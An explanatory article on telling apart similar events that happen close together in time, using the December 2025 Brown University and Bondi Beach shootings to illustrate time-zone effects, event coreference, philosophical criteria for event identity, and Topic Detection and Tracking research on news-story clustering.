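# Telling apart similar events that happen close together in time

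## When do two reports describe one event, and when two?

Telling similar events apart means working out whether two reports describe the same event or two events of the same kind, and then matching each detail to the right event. Reporters, police analysts and historians do this by reading closely. Computer scientists have tried to automate it since the 1990s, when they began sorting streams of news stories by event. Chatbots that search the web now have to do it whenever someone asks about the day's news. Mistakes are most likely when two events of the same type happen within hours or days of each other, because the reports then share many words and sometimes even a date.

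Two shootings in December 2025 are a good example. On Saturday the 13th, a masked man opened fire in a classroom where students were reviewing for an economics exam, in the Barus & Holley engineering building at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. He killed two students and wounded nine. *‘Unimaginably tragic’*, Bi and Ruiz's (2025) timeline for the student newspaper, puts the start at around 4:00 p.m. and the first emergency call at 4:05. *Brown external review identifies security, leadership gaps in mass shooting response* (Shea, 2026) dates the first reports of gunfire to 4:04. Investigators later identified the gunman as Claudio Manuel Neves Valente, a 48-year-old Portuguese national, according to Brown University's *Brown releases Safety and Security Action Plan to further strengthen preparedness* (2026).

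On Sunday the 14th, two gunmen fired into a crowd at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people. Emergency services received the call at about 6:40 p.m., according to the Australian Federal Police's *Bondi gunman formally charged by NSW Joint Counter Terrorism Team* (2025). Police shot and killed one gunman, Sajid Akram, at the scene. His son Naveed survived and faces 78 charges, with a committal hearing set for 24 February 2027, according to The Express Tribune's *Australian court sets February hearing for accused Bondi Beach gunman* (2026).

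| | Brown University | Bondi Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Mass shooting in a classroom | Mass shooting at a religious festival; police classify it as terrorism |
| Place | Providence, Rhode Island, United States | Sydney, New South Wales, Australia |
| Local time | Saturday 13 December 2025, about 4:04 p.m. | Sunday 14 December 2025, about 6:40 p.m. |
| Time in UTC | 13 December, 21:04 | 14 December, 07:40 |
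| Victims | 2 killed, 9 injured | 15 killed, just over 40 injured |
| Suspects | Claudio Manuel Neves Valente, 48, found dead on 18 December | Sajid Akram, 50, killed at the scene; Naveed Akram, 24 at the time, in custody |

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) is the standard against which the world's time zones are set. Providence was five hours behind UTC that weekend, and Sydney was eleven hours ahead. When both times are converted to UTC, the two attacks are 10 hours and 36 minutes apart. Subtracting one local time from the other gives 26 hours and 36 minutes, which is too long by the sixteen-hour time difference between the cities.

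### Event dates and publication dates

Whether the two attacks happened on the same day depends on the time zone. In Providence and in UTC, they fall on different dates. In Sydney, it was already 8:04 on Sunday morning when the shooting at Brown began, so both attacks fall on 14 December. In Los Angeles, it was still 11:40 on Saturday night when the shooting at Bondi began, so both fall on 13 December. A shared date is therefore weak evidence that two reports describe one event, and a one-day difference is weak evidence that they describe two.

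Publication dates can add to the confusion. The Associated Press report by Kruesi, Durkin Richer and McDermott (2025), *At least 2 killed and 8 injured hurt in shooting at Brown*, is stamped 13 December, 7:08 p.m. Eastern time. That is 12:08 a.m. on the 14th in UTC, so a database that files stories by UTC day puts this early account of the Brown shooting under the date of the Bondi attack. The Bloomberg story by Vercoe, Chandler and Pandey (2025), *Sixteen people killed in Bondi Beach Hanukkah terror attack*, is stamped 14 December, 4:45 p.m. Eastern time, when it was already Monday morning in Sydney.

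Words such as "yesterday" make this harder, because a reader has to know which day the writer was counting from. Loftus (2025), in *Shooting at Bondi Beach*, a live page on an Irish news site, wrote that 15 people had died "yesterday". The page is stamped as first published on 14 December and updated on the 15th. "Yesterday" is the correct day if counted from the update, but if counted from first publication it is 13 December, the date of the attack at Brown. A photo caption in ASIS International's *Mass Shooting at Hanukkah Festival Shocks Australia, Prompts Calls for Reforms* (2025) has "yesterday" next to "15 December", which is apparently the day the photographer took the picture. A program that attaches the nearest date to the nearest event would date the shooting a day late. The gap between an event and a report of it can also be far longer than a day. Brown University published its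 account of the attack there more than eight months after it happened.

### Mentions, attributes and three kinds of error

An event is one particular happening, with a time, a place and participants. An incident is a single newsworthy event, such as a shooting or a fire. A mention is a word or phrase in a text that refers to an event or an entity. Brown University's statement uses "the shooting", "the incident" and "the Dec. 13 tragedy", which are three mentions of one event. Event coreference is the relation between mentions of the same event, and resolving it means grouping mentions by event.

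To do that, a reader relies on event attributes, the details that identify an event and form the rows of the table above: its type, time, place, participants and outcome. Brown and Bondi count as similar events because they are distinct, have the same type and share another attribute, time, having happened within half a day of each other. Their remaining attributes make them easy to tell apart. Brown happened in a classroom in Rhode Island and Bondi on a beach in New South Wales, but Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, still confused the two in some of its answers that weekend.

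Attributes would settle whether two reports describe one event if the reports gave them correctly and in full, but in the first days they rarely do. Kruesi and colleagues reported eight injured at Brown, and the mayor of Providence raised the number to nine at 9:37 that evening, after learning of someone hit by shrapnel. For Bondi, The Independent's *Bondi Beach shooting* (2025) puts the attack at 6:47 p.m., seven minutes after the time in the police statement. The police counted 41 people taken to hospital, while The Express Tribune reported 42 injured. Vercoe and colleagues put sixteen dead in their headline and most others wrote fifteen, probably because the higher figure includes a suspected gunman, as the "at least 16" in the ASIS caption does. Naveed Akram's age also differs, 24 in December 2025 and 25 in October 2026, because he had a birthday in between.

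Someone who required these figures to match exactly would conclude that there had been several attacks at Bondi. This is a split error, which treats one event as two. A merge error treats two events as one. For example, a summary might say that "the weekend's mass shooting" left 17 people dead, when 17 is the sum of the two events' tolls. Comparing reports more loosely to avoid split errors makes merge errors more likely.

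Detail transfer is a different failure, in which an account gives one event an attribute that belongs to another, even when it acknowledges both events. Loftus describes a video of Ahmed al Ahmed tackling one of the Bondi gunmen. An account would transfer a detail if it correctly listed two shootings, in Providence and in Sydney, but said that al Ahmed disarmed the man at Brown. Counting the events would not reveal this error, because the number is right.

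### What makes an event one event

Philosophers have asked more generally when "two" events are really one. In *The Individuation of Events* (1969), Donald Davidson first proposed that events are identical exactly when they have all the same causes and all the same effects. W. V. Quine objected that this test is circular. Causes and effects are themselves events, so checking whether two events share a cause requires already knowing when two causes are the same. Davidson accepted the objection in 1985 and adopted Quine's criterion, by which events are identical exactly when they occupy the same place at the same time. In *Events as Property Exemplifications* (1976), Jaegwon Kim instead treated an event as a subject's having a property at a time, written [x, P, t]. On this view, the events [x, P, t] and [y, Q, t′] are identical only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′.

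All three criteria separate Brown from Bondi. They come apart over events that coincide in space and time, for which Davidson's own example was a metal ball that grows warmer during the same minute in which it rotates. The ball is in one place throughout. By the place-and-time criterion its warming and its rotation are therefore a single event, which strikes many people as wrong. Kim's criterion makes them two, because growing warm and rotating are different properties. Davidson's first criterion also makes them two, provided that they differ in some cause or effect, as they would if a flame heated the ball while a motor turned it. (Davidson did consider a way of holding on to one event, by identifying both changes with the motions of the ball's particles.)

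The sixteenth death at Bondi is an example from the news. Police officers shot Sajid Akram on the same beach, and within the same few minutes, as the gunmen were shooting at the crowd. A physicist could assign the two shootings slightly different regions of space, but a news report gives only "Bondi Beach" and "Sunday evening" for both, so its place and time don't distinguish them. Type doesn't either, since both are shootings. Kim's subject does, because officers fired in one and gunmen in the other. Causation also distinguishes them, because the attack caused the police to fire and no event causes itself. Whether the correct toll is 15 or 16 depends on whether one counts the police shooting as part of the attack.

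A drawback of Kim's criterion is that it produces a great many events. Shooting a student and killing a student are different properties, so by this test the gunman at Brown did two things to each victim who died. On Davidson's view, they are one event under two descriptions. Newspaper readers agree with Davidson, and people who mark up news text for research generally do too. The place-and-time criterion is the most usable of the three for sorting reports, because a first report nearly always includes a place and a rough time, while the causes may take months to establish. It has to allow for small discrepancies, though, or reports that put one attack at 6:40 and at 6:47 will be counted as two attacks. When two events happen at the same place and time, it also needs information about the participants to tell them apart.

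### One attack, several attacks, or parts of one

None of these criteria settles how much to count as a single event, which is the question of granularity. On the Monday night after the attack at Brown, someone killed Nuno F.G. Loureiro, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, at his home in Brookline, some 50 miles away. The FBI at first knew of no links between the cases, as Fortune (2025) recounts, but investigators then tied both to Neves Valente. The shootings were still separate events, with different places, times and victims, but they were now also part of a larger event, one man's series of attacks. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, treated them this way in its *Update on Investigation into Brown University and Brookline Shootings*, with one investigation and "shootings" in the plural. The death toll depends on which event is being counted.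 Brown University counts two dead on its campus, and a count for the whole series reaches four, with Loureiro and the gunman.

One event can also be divided into smaller ones. A newspaper treats the attack at Bondi as one shooting, while a court treats it as a set of acts against particular people. When police first charged Naveed Akram over the attack, they listed 59 offences, including 15 counts of murder and 40 of wounding or causing grievous bodily harm with intent to murder.

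Earthquakes raise the same difficulty, and there is no human intention to help settle it. On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey and northern Syria, and a magnitude 7.5 earthquake followed about nine hours later. Some accounts describe the second as an aftershock, while others describe the two as a pair of main shocks. Seismologists catalogue them separately, but the usual death toll of more than 50,000 covers both. Recording that number for the first earthquake alone would wrongly include deaths caused by the second.

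While marking which mentions in news texts referred to the same event, Eduard Hovy and co-authors proposed three levels of identity in *Events are Not Simple* (2013): full, partial and none. Partial identity has two main forms. In membership, one mention refers to a set of events of the same kind and the other to one event in the set, as with "the Brown University and Brookline shootings" and "the shooting in Brookline". In the subevent relation, one mention refers to a larger event that unfolds in a familiar sequence and the other to a step in it, as with the attack at Bondi and the arrest that ended it.

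The middle level matters because full coreference is transitive. If mention A refers to the same event as B, and B to the same event as C, then A and C must corefer too. Suppose an annotator who can choose only "same" or "different" links both "the shooting at Brown" and "the shooting in Brookline" to "the shootings". Together, these links imply that the two shootings were the same event, so the annotator has made a merge error without ever comparing them. With a label for membership, the annotator can mark both links as partial and avoid the error.

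More labels do not remove disagreement, however, because some phrases are vague about how much they cover. Shea's article refers to "the mass shooting" at Brown, but it also quotes a summary by Teneo Risk, the consultancy Brown hired to review the shooting, in which "the events of Dec. 13" demonstrate the university's need for more emergency management staff. One annotator will decide that the two phrases refer to the same event, since "the events of" followed by a date is a common, tactful way to refer to a massacre. Another will decide that the shooting is only part of "the events", because a gunman's attack does not by itself show that a university has too few staff. The response showed that, for example when calls and radio traffic overwhelmed two campus dispatchers within minutes. The annotators disagree even though both have read the passage carefully and know exactly what happened.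 A written guideline can impose one answer, but the guidelines for different annotated collections have not all imposed the same one.

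## Why does comparing the wording of news stories fail to separate similar events?

Reports of different bombings use similar words, because most bombings involve an explosion, casualties and police. The words that distinguish the bombings, mainly names and dates, make up a small share of each report. A program that measures how much wording two texts share may therefore rate the first reports of two different bombings as more alike than two reports of the same bombing. Computer scientists encountered this problem in the late 1990s and spent most of the next decade on it, with modest success.

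### Topic Detection and Tracking

Much of that work was done in Topic Detection and Tracking, a research programme under the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its pilot study ran from September 1996 to October 1997, with teams from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Dragon Systems, a speech-recognition company. Allan, Carbonell and colleagues report in *Topic Detection and Tracking Pilot Study* (1998) that the teams used nearly 16,000 stories from July 1994 to June 1995, about half from Reuters and half from transcripts of CNN broadcasts. Annotators marked every story YES, NO or BRIEF for each of 25 events, with BRIEF meaning that less than a tenth of the story was about the event. Makkonen recounts in *Semantic Classes in Topic Detection and Tracking* (2009) that yearly evaluations followed from 1998 to 2004, and that the last collection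 held more than 400,000 stories in English, Chinese and Arabic.

The pilot had three tasks. Segmentation meant cutting a continuous transcript into separate stories. Tracking meant finding later stories about an event, given a few earlier ones. Detection meant finding events that nobody had pointed out in advance, either by sorting a finished collection or by deciding on each story as it arrived. In the story-by-story version, called first-story detection or new event detection, the program must decide at once whether a story reports an event not seen before. Later evaluations added link detection, which meant deciding only whether two given stories discuss the same topic.

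The pilot defined an event as "some unique thing that happens at some point in time". This covered the eruption of Mount Pinatubo on 15 June 1991 but not volcanic eruptions in general. The later evaluations used a broader unit, the topic, defined as "a seminal event or activity, along with directly related events and activities" (quoted in Kumaran and Allan, 2004, *Text Classification and Named Entities for New Event Detection*). If an oil tanker sinks, the topic includes the sinking and the pollution, salvage work and commercial damage that follow.

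This rule settles some questions about how finely to separate events, but which events count as "directly related" can change as facts come in. The killing in Brookline, for example, would have started a new topic, then become part of an existing one once investigators tied it to the gunman at Brown. The pilot also treated each story as discussing at most one event, although ten stories in its collection were labeled with more than one. A program built on that assumption would have to file an article comparing the attacks at Brown and Bondi under only one of them.

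The evaluators scored systems with a detection cost:

C = C_miss × P_miss × P_target + C_fa × P_fa × (1 − P_target)

In first-story detection, P_miss is the share of first stories that the program labels old, and P_fa is the share of other stories that it labels new. A miss is a merge error, because the program has mistaken a new event for an earlier one. A false alarm is a split error. By convention, a miss had a weight of 1, a false alarm had a weight of 0.1, and P_target, the assumed share of first stories, was 0.02.

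Makkonen ran a standard detector on TDT-3, a collection of news from October to December 1998. At its best threshold, it missed 43 of 105 first stories, a rate of 0.4095, and its false-alarm rate was 0.0310. Its detection cost is 1 × 0.4095 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.0310 × 0.98 = 0.01123. Evaluators then divided this by 0.02, the cost of labelling every story old, so that a perfect system scores 0 and one that labels every story old scores 1. The detector scored 0.5614.

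The formula also affects which mistakes a system makes. With these settings, one extra percentage point of false alarms worsens the score as much as 4.9 extra points of misses. A team that tunes its detector for the best score will therefore accept many merge errors to avoid a few splits, which helps explain why a system can score fairly well while missing two in five first stories.

### The standard detector

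Most teams built their first-story detectors in roughly the same way:

1. The program turns each story into a list of words. It drops very common ones such as "the", cuts the rest to their stems, so that "bombed" and "bombing" count as the same word, and ignores word order. Makkonen's version also removes all numbers from the text, since keeping them had made no difference to accuracy, and death tolls and ages disappear with them.
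2. It gives each word a weight. In a common scheme the weight is (1 + log f) × log(1 + m/d), where f is the number of times the word occurs in the story, m is the number of stories in the collection and d is the number of stories containing the word. Rare words get high weights. The list of weights is the story's vector.
3. It compares the new story with each earlier one by cosine similarity. For every word that the two stories share, it multiplies the two weights, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result runs from 0, for no shared words, to 1, for identical proportions of the same words.
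4. It finds the nearest neighbour, the earlier story with the highest similarity. If that similarity is below a threshold, the program labels the new story a first story. Otherwise it labels the story old.

The University of Massachusetts group used this design with up to 1,000 words per story and a threshold of 0.21, according to *Detections, Bounds, and Timelines* by Allan, Lavrenko and colleagues. Small changes to the threshold made the results worse. On six months of practice data, the error score rose from 0.6504 at 0.21 to 0.7024 at 0.20 and 0.7315 at 0.22. In the official test on new data, the system's error score was 0.8110.

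An invented example shows how the method goes wrong. Bombs explode at markets in two towns, Arden and Belmont. Report A is the first report from Arden, B is a later report about an arrest there, and C is the first report from Belmont. Each ordinary word has a weight of 2, and each town's name has a weight of 4 because it is rarer.

| Report | Ordinary words, weight 2 each | Name, weight 4 |
|---|---|---|
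| A: Arden, first report | bomb, explosion, market, killed, injured, police | Arden |
| B: Arden, the arrest | bomb, arrest, suspect, court, van, brother | Arden |
| C: Belmont, first report | bomb, explosion, market, killed, injured, police | Belmont |

Each vector has length √(6 × 2² + 4²) = √40, so the divisor is 40 for every pair. A and B share "bomb" and "Arden", which gives (4 + 16)/40 = 0.50. A and C share all six ordinary words and no name, which gives 24/40 = 0.60. The reports of two different bombings therefore score higher than the two reports of the same bombing. No threshold can sort these reports correctly, because any threshold low enough to group A with B also groups A with C.

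Real collections contain many pairs of stories that share wording but report different events. One story that Kumaran and Allan examined reported a huge dinosaur nesting site in Argentina. The story that matched it most closely was about a team in California using a hospital scanner on dinosaur eggs from China. "Dinosaur" and "eggs" are rare in the news, so the weighting meant to bring out differences between the stories made the match stronger.

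Similar events are only one source of error. Makkonen read 100 false alarms from a tracking test, which were stories the program had wrongly attached to a topic, and traced slightly over 20 to confusion between similar events or topics. About 30 came from long articles on politics or culture that shared general vocabulary and a few famous names. Among 25 missed first stories, three involved another event of the same type, while seven involved the same people doing something else. In one of the seven, President Clinton met victims of a school shooting in Oregon, and on the same day his plane landed at an Oregon airport where someone had found a possible bomb.

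Makkonen also looked at the most frequent words that matched stories shared. Names made up 17% of these words when the match was correct and 11% when it was wrong. In both cases, most of the similarity score came from ordinary vocabulary, so the score was a poor indicator of whether the names agreed.

### Why tracking errors add up

A programmer can build a first-story detector out of trackers. The first story in the stream starts a topic, and a tracker looks for more stories like it. Any later story that no tracker accepts is treated as new and gets a tracker of its own. This would find every first story if tracking were perfect, but with imperfect tracking, the detector misses a new story if any one of the trackers already running wrongly accepts it.

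Suppose each of n trackers wrongly accepts an unrelated story with probability p. The chance that at least one does so ranges from p, if they all err on the same stories, to np (capped at 1), if no two err on the same story. If their errors are independent, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 500 trackers, that is 87% at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and 9.5% at a rate of 0.02%. Real errors are not independent, since a tracker following one plane crash is much more likely to accept another plane crash than an election, but the example shows why a tracker that looks accurate can make a poor detector.

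In *First Story Detection in TDT is Hard* (2000), James Allan, Victor Lavrenko and Hubert Jin used the error rates of existing trackers to calculate upper and lower bounds of this kind for a detector built on them. The measured errors of the Massachusetts detector fell between those bounds, they report, so it was already doing about as well as its design allowed.

Allan and colleagues then worked backwards from a detector they considered acceptable for many purposes, one that misses fewer than 10% of first stories with 0.5% false alarms. They calculated that tracking would have to improve 20-fold to make this possible. Makkonen gives the target as 10% misses with 1% false alarms, and says it requires tracking with about 1% misses and 0.02% false alarms. Allan's group saw little reason to expect such an improvement, because years of research on filtering documents by subject had reached about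 the same accuracy as their trackers. The bound applies only to detectors built on tracking, and the group said first-story detection might be solvable some other way.

Detection gets worse in larger collections, as one would expect if each earlier story is another chance of a false match. The lowest detection cost of Makkonen's standard detector rose from 0.47 on TDT-2 to 0.56 on TDT-3 and 0.88 on TDT-5, the largest collection.

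### Giving names more weight

Giving more weight to the towns' names can separate the two bombings in the example only because they happened in different towns. If the names had weight 5 instead of 4, the two reports from Arden would score 0.59 and the two first reports 0.49, and a threshold between those numbers would sort all three reports correctly. If both bombs had gone off in Arden, however, reports A and C would contain exactly the same words and score 1.00 at any weight.

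Names also produce false matches. Kumaran and Allan describe a story about a rally in Tehran against the rejection of election candidates. The detector matched it to a story about the closure of an Iranian newspaper because both named Iran and President Khatami. Ignoring the names and comparing the other words would have been better in this case.

Kumaran and Allan's 2004 system gave each story three vectors, one for all its words, one for names (including dates and numbers) and one for everything else. A classifier sorted stories into thirteen categories, and simple rules decided which extra comparison to use in each. Names helped to separate legal and criminal cases, the other words helped with elections, and neither clearly helped with financial news. The system also ignored the 300 most frequent words in each category. The official error score, where lower is better, fell from 0.5723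 to 0.5229 on TDT-3 but rose from 0.5144 to 0.5510 on TDT-4, which the rules had not been fitted to. Kumaran and Allan noted that the new system still missed fewer first stories on TDT-4 at low false-alarm rates.

A year later, Kumaran and Allan (2005), in *Using Names and Topics for New Event Detection*, replaced the hand-made rules with a support vector machine, a program that learns from examples where to draw the line between two classes. They gave it the same three similarities for 185 new stories and 7,800 old ones. One version of the classifier lowered the detection cost from 0.585 to 0.540 on TDT-2 and from 0.701 to 0.661 on TDT-5, and both gains were statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from recognising old stories more confidently, which prevents split errors. The classifier helped less with new stories that resembled earlier ones, which are the cases where similar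 events merge.

The 2005 method also relies on the assumption that stories on one topic share both names and vocabulary. After a natural disaster, a newspaper may run articles about individual survivors that share little with the first report except the name of the disaster or the place. Spoken news was harder to handle because automatic transcripts lose capital letters and garble names. When transcripts were included, the baseline cost on TDT-2 was 0.640, and adding names through a simple linear classifier raised it to 0.653. After the researchers retrained their name-finding program on text made to look like a transcript, the cost fell to 0.608.

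In *Topic-conditioned Novelty Detection* (2002), Yiming Yang and co-authors first sorted stories into categories such as airplane accidents, then looked for new events only within each category. A word that appears in every report of a bombing doesn't help tell bombings apart, so it gets a low weight when weights are calculated from bombing stories alone. If the six words that A and C share dropped from weight 2 to 0.5, the similarity of the two first reports would fall from 0.60 to 0.09, while the two Arden reports would score 0.65. Yang's group reported considerable gains over its own baseline and found that place names were the most informative kind of name, according to Makkonen.

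Those experiments used a different collection, and the gains did not carry over. When Kumaran and Allan compared stories only within the programme's official categories, they called the result a failure. One story can belong to several categories, and if the classifier puts it in the wrong one, the system never compares it with the right earlier stories. They thought the idea might work with much narrower categories.

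Makkonen divided the vectors further, with separate ones for people, organisations, places and ordinary terms, and later for times. A support vector machine combined the similarities. Some versions used a geographical database, so that two nearby places could count as partly similar even when their names differed. In tracking, the separate vectors improved accuracy by 10 to 30%. In first-story detection, the best detection cost fell from 0.4523 to 0.3570 on TDT-2, from 0.5614 to 0.5462 on TDT-3 and from 0.8492 to 0.8174 on TDT-5. Only the improvement on TDT-2 was significant at the 95% level. The geographical database did not improve first-story detection.

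Makkonen recounts that Margaret Connell and co-authors at Massachusetts tried setting the similarity of two stories to zero when the people, places and organisations they named all differed enough, but plain cosine similarity did better in their experiments. Two reports of one event can easily name different people, especially when one quotes a minister and the other a survivor, so a strict rule like this will separate reports of the same event.

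### When closeness in time misleads

News about an event tends to come in a burst and then die away, so many systems reduce the similarity of two stories as the gap between their publication dates grows. Makkonen multiplies the similarity by exp(−α|t_d − t_c|/T_c), where t_d is the date of the new story, t_c is the date of the latest story in the topic, T_c is the number of days the topic has lasted, and α controls how fast the factor falls. A story about a new earthquake then matches stories about last year's earthquake less strongly, as intended.

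For two events on the same day, the gap is zero and the factor is 1, so the decay doesn't weaken a false match between them, but it does weaken true matches with later reports. With α = 1 and T_c = 14 days, a story that appears seven days later keeps 61% of its similarity. In the earlier example, the first reports from Arden and Belmont still score 0.60 if they appear on the same day, while the report of the arrest a week later drops from 0.50 to 0.30, which widens the wrong match's lead. Systems that add a bonus for closeness in time can even lift two similar events over a threshold that their wording alone would not have reached.

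Makkonen's counts on TDT-2 show that a shared date is weak evidence that two stories are on the same topic. The program gave each word the date of the nearest time expression in the text or, if there was none, the date of publication. Of the words that two stories shared, 19% had matching dates when the stories were on the same topic, compared with 4% when they were on different topics. A matching date therefore does favour the same topic, but pairs of stories on different topics are far more common. There were 14,340 same-day matches within topics and 576,852 across topics, so only 2.4% of the same-day matches came from stories on the same topic.

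Makkonen tried to improve the time feature by dating each word separately, an idea that came from Davidson's analysis of sentences about actions. A 1998 story may mention both the July 1997 coup in Cambodia and the elections due in July 1998, and its publication date fits neither. Makkonen's program would match "coup" most strongly with other uses of the word that refer to July 1997. Dating words separately improved tracking by about another 10% on the largest collection, but first-story detection by only about 1%.

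The method does little to separate events that are close together. For two single dates k days apart, it reduces the value of a shared word by a fraction β × log(1 + k), and the trained values of β were between 0 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, a word keeps 93% of its value when the dates are one day apart, and 41% when they are a year apart. The method measures time in whole days, so it treats the morning and evening of the same day as the same time. For the attacks at Brown and Bondi, the reduction would be at most 7%.

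Exact times could be strong evidence that two events differ. If two bombings in one town have reliable start times four hours apart, they cannot be the same explosion. But a system can use this evidence only if it extracts the event's time from the text, because the publication date doesn't provide it. A fixed cut-off in days, which some incident databases also use, has the same weakness. It removes old events from the comparison but leaves the recent ones, which are the hardest to separate.

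### News streams since 2018

Later systems kept time as a feature while improving the comparison of texts. In *Multilingual Clustering of Streaming News* (2018), Sebastião Miranda and co-authors scored the gap between publication dates on a bell-shaped curve that peaks when the dates coincide, and had a program learn how much weight to give that score relative to the similarity of words and names. In *Event-Driven News Stream Clustering using Entity-Aware Contextual Embeddings* (2021), Kailash Karthik Saravanakumar and co-authors combined word weights and time with embeddings, which are vectors from a neural language model. Embeddings place texts with similar meanings near each other even when the words differ. This helps to match "blast" with "explosion" in two reports of one bombing, but it also brings reports of different bombings closer together.

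Speed remains a reason to rely on recency. *Real-time News Story Identification* (2025) explains that a monitoring service cannot regroup its whole archive whenever an article arrives. Its system uses online clustering, which first gathers articles into small groups and later merges these into larger ones. A fading factor gives older articles less weight, and other rules limit groups by publication time. *Online Density-Based Clustering for Real-Time Narrative Evolution Monitoring* (2026) tests similar algorithms on Ukrainian news sites, Telegram channels and user comments, which together produce about 17,000 documents a day. The existing production system groups this material afresh for each daily report, and publication dates cannot separate events within a batch that covers a single day.

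Even test data can be selected using the similarity it might help to examine. *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* (2026) introduces StreamBench, which tests how language models handle news streams in which several events unfold at once. It contains six long-running news stories, including three from 2025 with 768, 1,135 and 724 articles. To assemble the 2025 articles, the researchers searched for up to 30 per event, compared each article's embedding with that of an event summary, and removed any article with a similarity below 0.6. This filter removes articles on unrelated subjects, but an article about a similar event in the same week could easily pass.

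*NTS-CoT* (2026), a system that writes timelines from news, uses similarity only to find candidates. It retrieves earlier summaries whose vectors resemble the new one's, then uses a language model to judge whether each pair describes the same event. This is closer to the pairwise scoring of mentions in event coreference, and a model that processes both texts together can pick up that one bomb exploded in Arden and the other in Belmont. A wrong answer can still seriously distort the timeline, because the system gives each group of summaries its most frequent date and treats larger groups as more important. If the model grouped six summaries of the Bondi attack, dated 14 December, with four of the Brown shooting, dated 13 December, the timeline would show a single event with exaggerated importance and the wrong date for the Brown shooting.

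## How do systems decide that two mentions refer to the same event?

Assigning each article to one event doesn't settle which event each mention inside it refers to. A report on the attack at Bondi may also mention the shooting at Brown the day before, so "shooting" could refer to either one. Event coreference systems resolve this by comparing mentions instead of whole articles. When the mentions come from different articles, researchers call the task cross-document coreference resolution. The term also covers people and places, but the field mostly uses it for events, according to *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets* (2026).

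Most systems find the mentions, group the documents, score pairs of mentions and then cluster the mentions using those scores. Two short invented reports, built on facts about the attacks, show how each step works and where it can fail:

- Brown report: "A shooting at Brown University on Saturday killed two students. Police said the shooting began during a review session."
- Bondi report: "A shooting at Bondi Beach on Sunday killed 15 people. Police said the shooting began during a Hanukkah celebration."

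### Finding mentions and grouping documents

The program first marks the words that refer to events, called triggers, and the people, places and times that go with them, called arguments. In the first sentence about Brown, "shooting" and "killed" are triggers, and "two students" is an argument of "killed". In *Joint Entity and Event Coreference Resolution across Documents*, Lee, Recasens and colleagues (2012) treated all noun phrases, all pronouns and nearly all verbs as possible mentions. They did not separate events from entities at this stage, because a noun such as "earthquake" is hard to classify. Many later experiments skip this step and start from mentions that human annotators have marked, so their results leave out any errors a program would make in finding mentions.

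Next, the program groups the documents by topic, then compares only mentions within the same group. This saves time and prevents some mistakes. Lee and colleagues give the example of "hit", which means one thing in earthquake reports and another in crime reports. If the Brown and Bondi reports end up in different groups, no later step can merge the two shootings. But the grouping usually relies on shared wording, which is a poor way to tell similar events apart. Its only mistake in Lee and colleagues' training data was to put reports of two different earthquakes together.

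Grouping articles by story can matter more than comparing mentions afterward. Barhom, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Joint Modeling of Cross-document Entity and Event Coreference Resolution*, tested their system on ECB+, a news collection that pairs similar events, such as two actresses each entering a rehab centre. Their program produced 20 groups, matching the number of separate stories in the test set, and sorted the articles almost perfectly. Adding this step to an earlier neural system raised its score from 69.0 to 73.6 out of 100. The grouping therefore probably prevented much of the potential confusion between the two actresses before the system compared any mentions.

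### How one wrong link merges two events

For each pair of mentions in a group, a scorer estimates how likely they are to refer to the same event, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the Brown and Bondi reports have ended up in one group. Their first sentences differ in place, day and victims, which gives the scorer plenty to go on. Their second sentences both begin "Police said the shooting began during a", and only the last two words differ. A mediocre scorer might produce these numbers for the four mentions of "shooting":

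| Pair of mentions | Score | Same event? |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, first and second sentences | 0.90 | Yes |
| Bondi, first and second sentences | 0.92 | Yes |
| Brown first, Bondi first | 0.10 | No |
| Brown first, Bondi second | 0.20 | No |
| Brown second, Bondi first | 0.20 | No |
| Brown second, Bondi second | 0.55 | No |

If the program counts any score above 0.5 as a link, it gets five of the six pairs right. The simplest way to form clusters is to treat all mentions joined by a chain of links as one event. Here, Brown's first sentence is linked to Brown's second, which is wrongly linked to Bondi's second, which is linked to Bondi's first. All four mentions therefore end up in one cluster, and the two attacks are merged even though the program had confidently told their first sentences apart.

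Longer articles make this worse. With 20 mentions of Brown and 30 of Bondi, there are 600 cross-event pairs, and any one of them can join the two clusters. If the scorer has a 0.1% chance of wrongly linking each pair, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong link is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. Ahmed, Nath and colleagues (2023), in *2\*n is better than n^2*, formed clusters by chaining and found that wrong links between pairs as close as "British hiker" and "New Zealand hiker" had joined two big clusters.

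Barhom and colleagues instead merged clusters by the average score of the mention pairs between them. Their program starts with each event mention in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the highest average, stopping when no average exceeds 0.5. In the example, it first joins the two Bondi mentions and then the two Brown mentions. The four remaining scores average (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.55)/4 = 0.26, so the two events stay separate.

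Averaging gives less protection when the wrong link is also the strongest. If the two second sentences scored 0.95 instead of 0.55, the program would join them first. Bondi's first sentence would then join that pair with an average of (0.92 + 0.20)/2 = 0.56, and Brown's first sentence would stay separate, with an average of (0.90 + 0.10 + 0.20)/3 = 0.40. The program would correctly report two events but place the review session at Bondi, so the single bad score would cause a detail transfer instead of a merge error.

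Lee and colleagues trained their program to predict the quality of each merge, which they defined as the share of new links that are correct. Suppose a cluster contains three mentions of Brown and, by mistake, one of Bondi. Merging it with four more mentions of Brown creates 4 × 4 = 16 new links, of which 12 are correct, so the quality is 0.75. The program makes any merge with a predicted quality above 0.5. This is sensible when most clusters already contain some errors, but it leaves the mistaken mention of Bondi in the cluster.

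### Resolving people and places together with events

Two reports of shootings with different victims describe different shootings. To use this fact, a program has to determine whether the reports refer to the same victims, which is itself a coreference problem. Two people or two towns can share a name, and one report may give a man's name while another calls him "a 48-year-old".

Amit Bagga and Breck Baldwin began with people who share a name, in 1998. From each article mentioning a John Smith, their program collected the sentences that referred to him, including those that said only "he", and compared the collections by cosine similarity. On 197 articles from *The New York Times*, 98% of the links it made were correct, and it found 80% of the links it should have made. The words around a name were usually enough to tell one John Smith from another.

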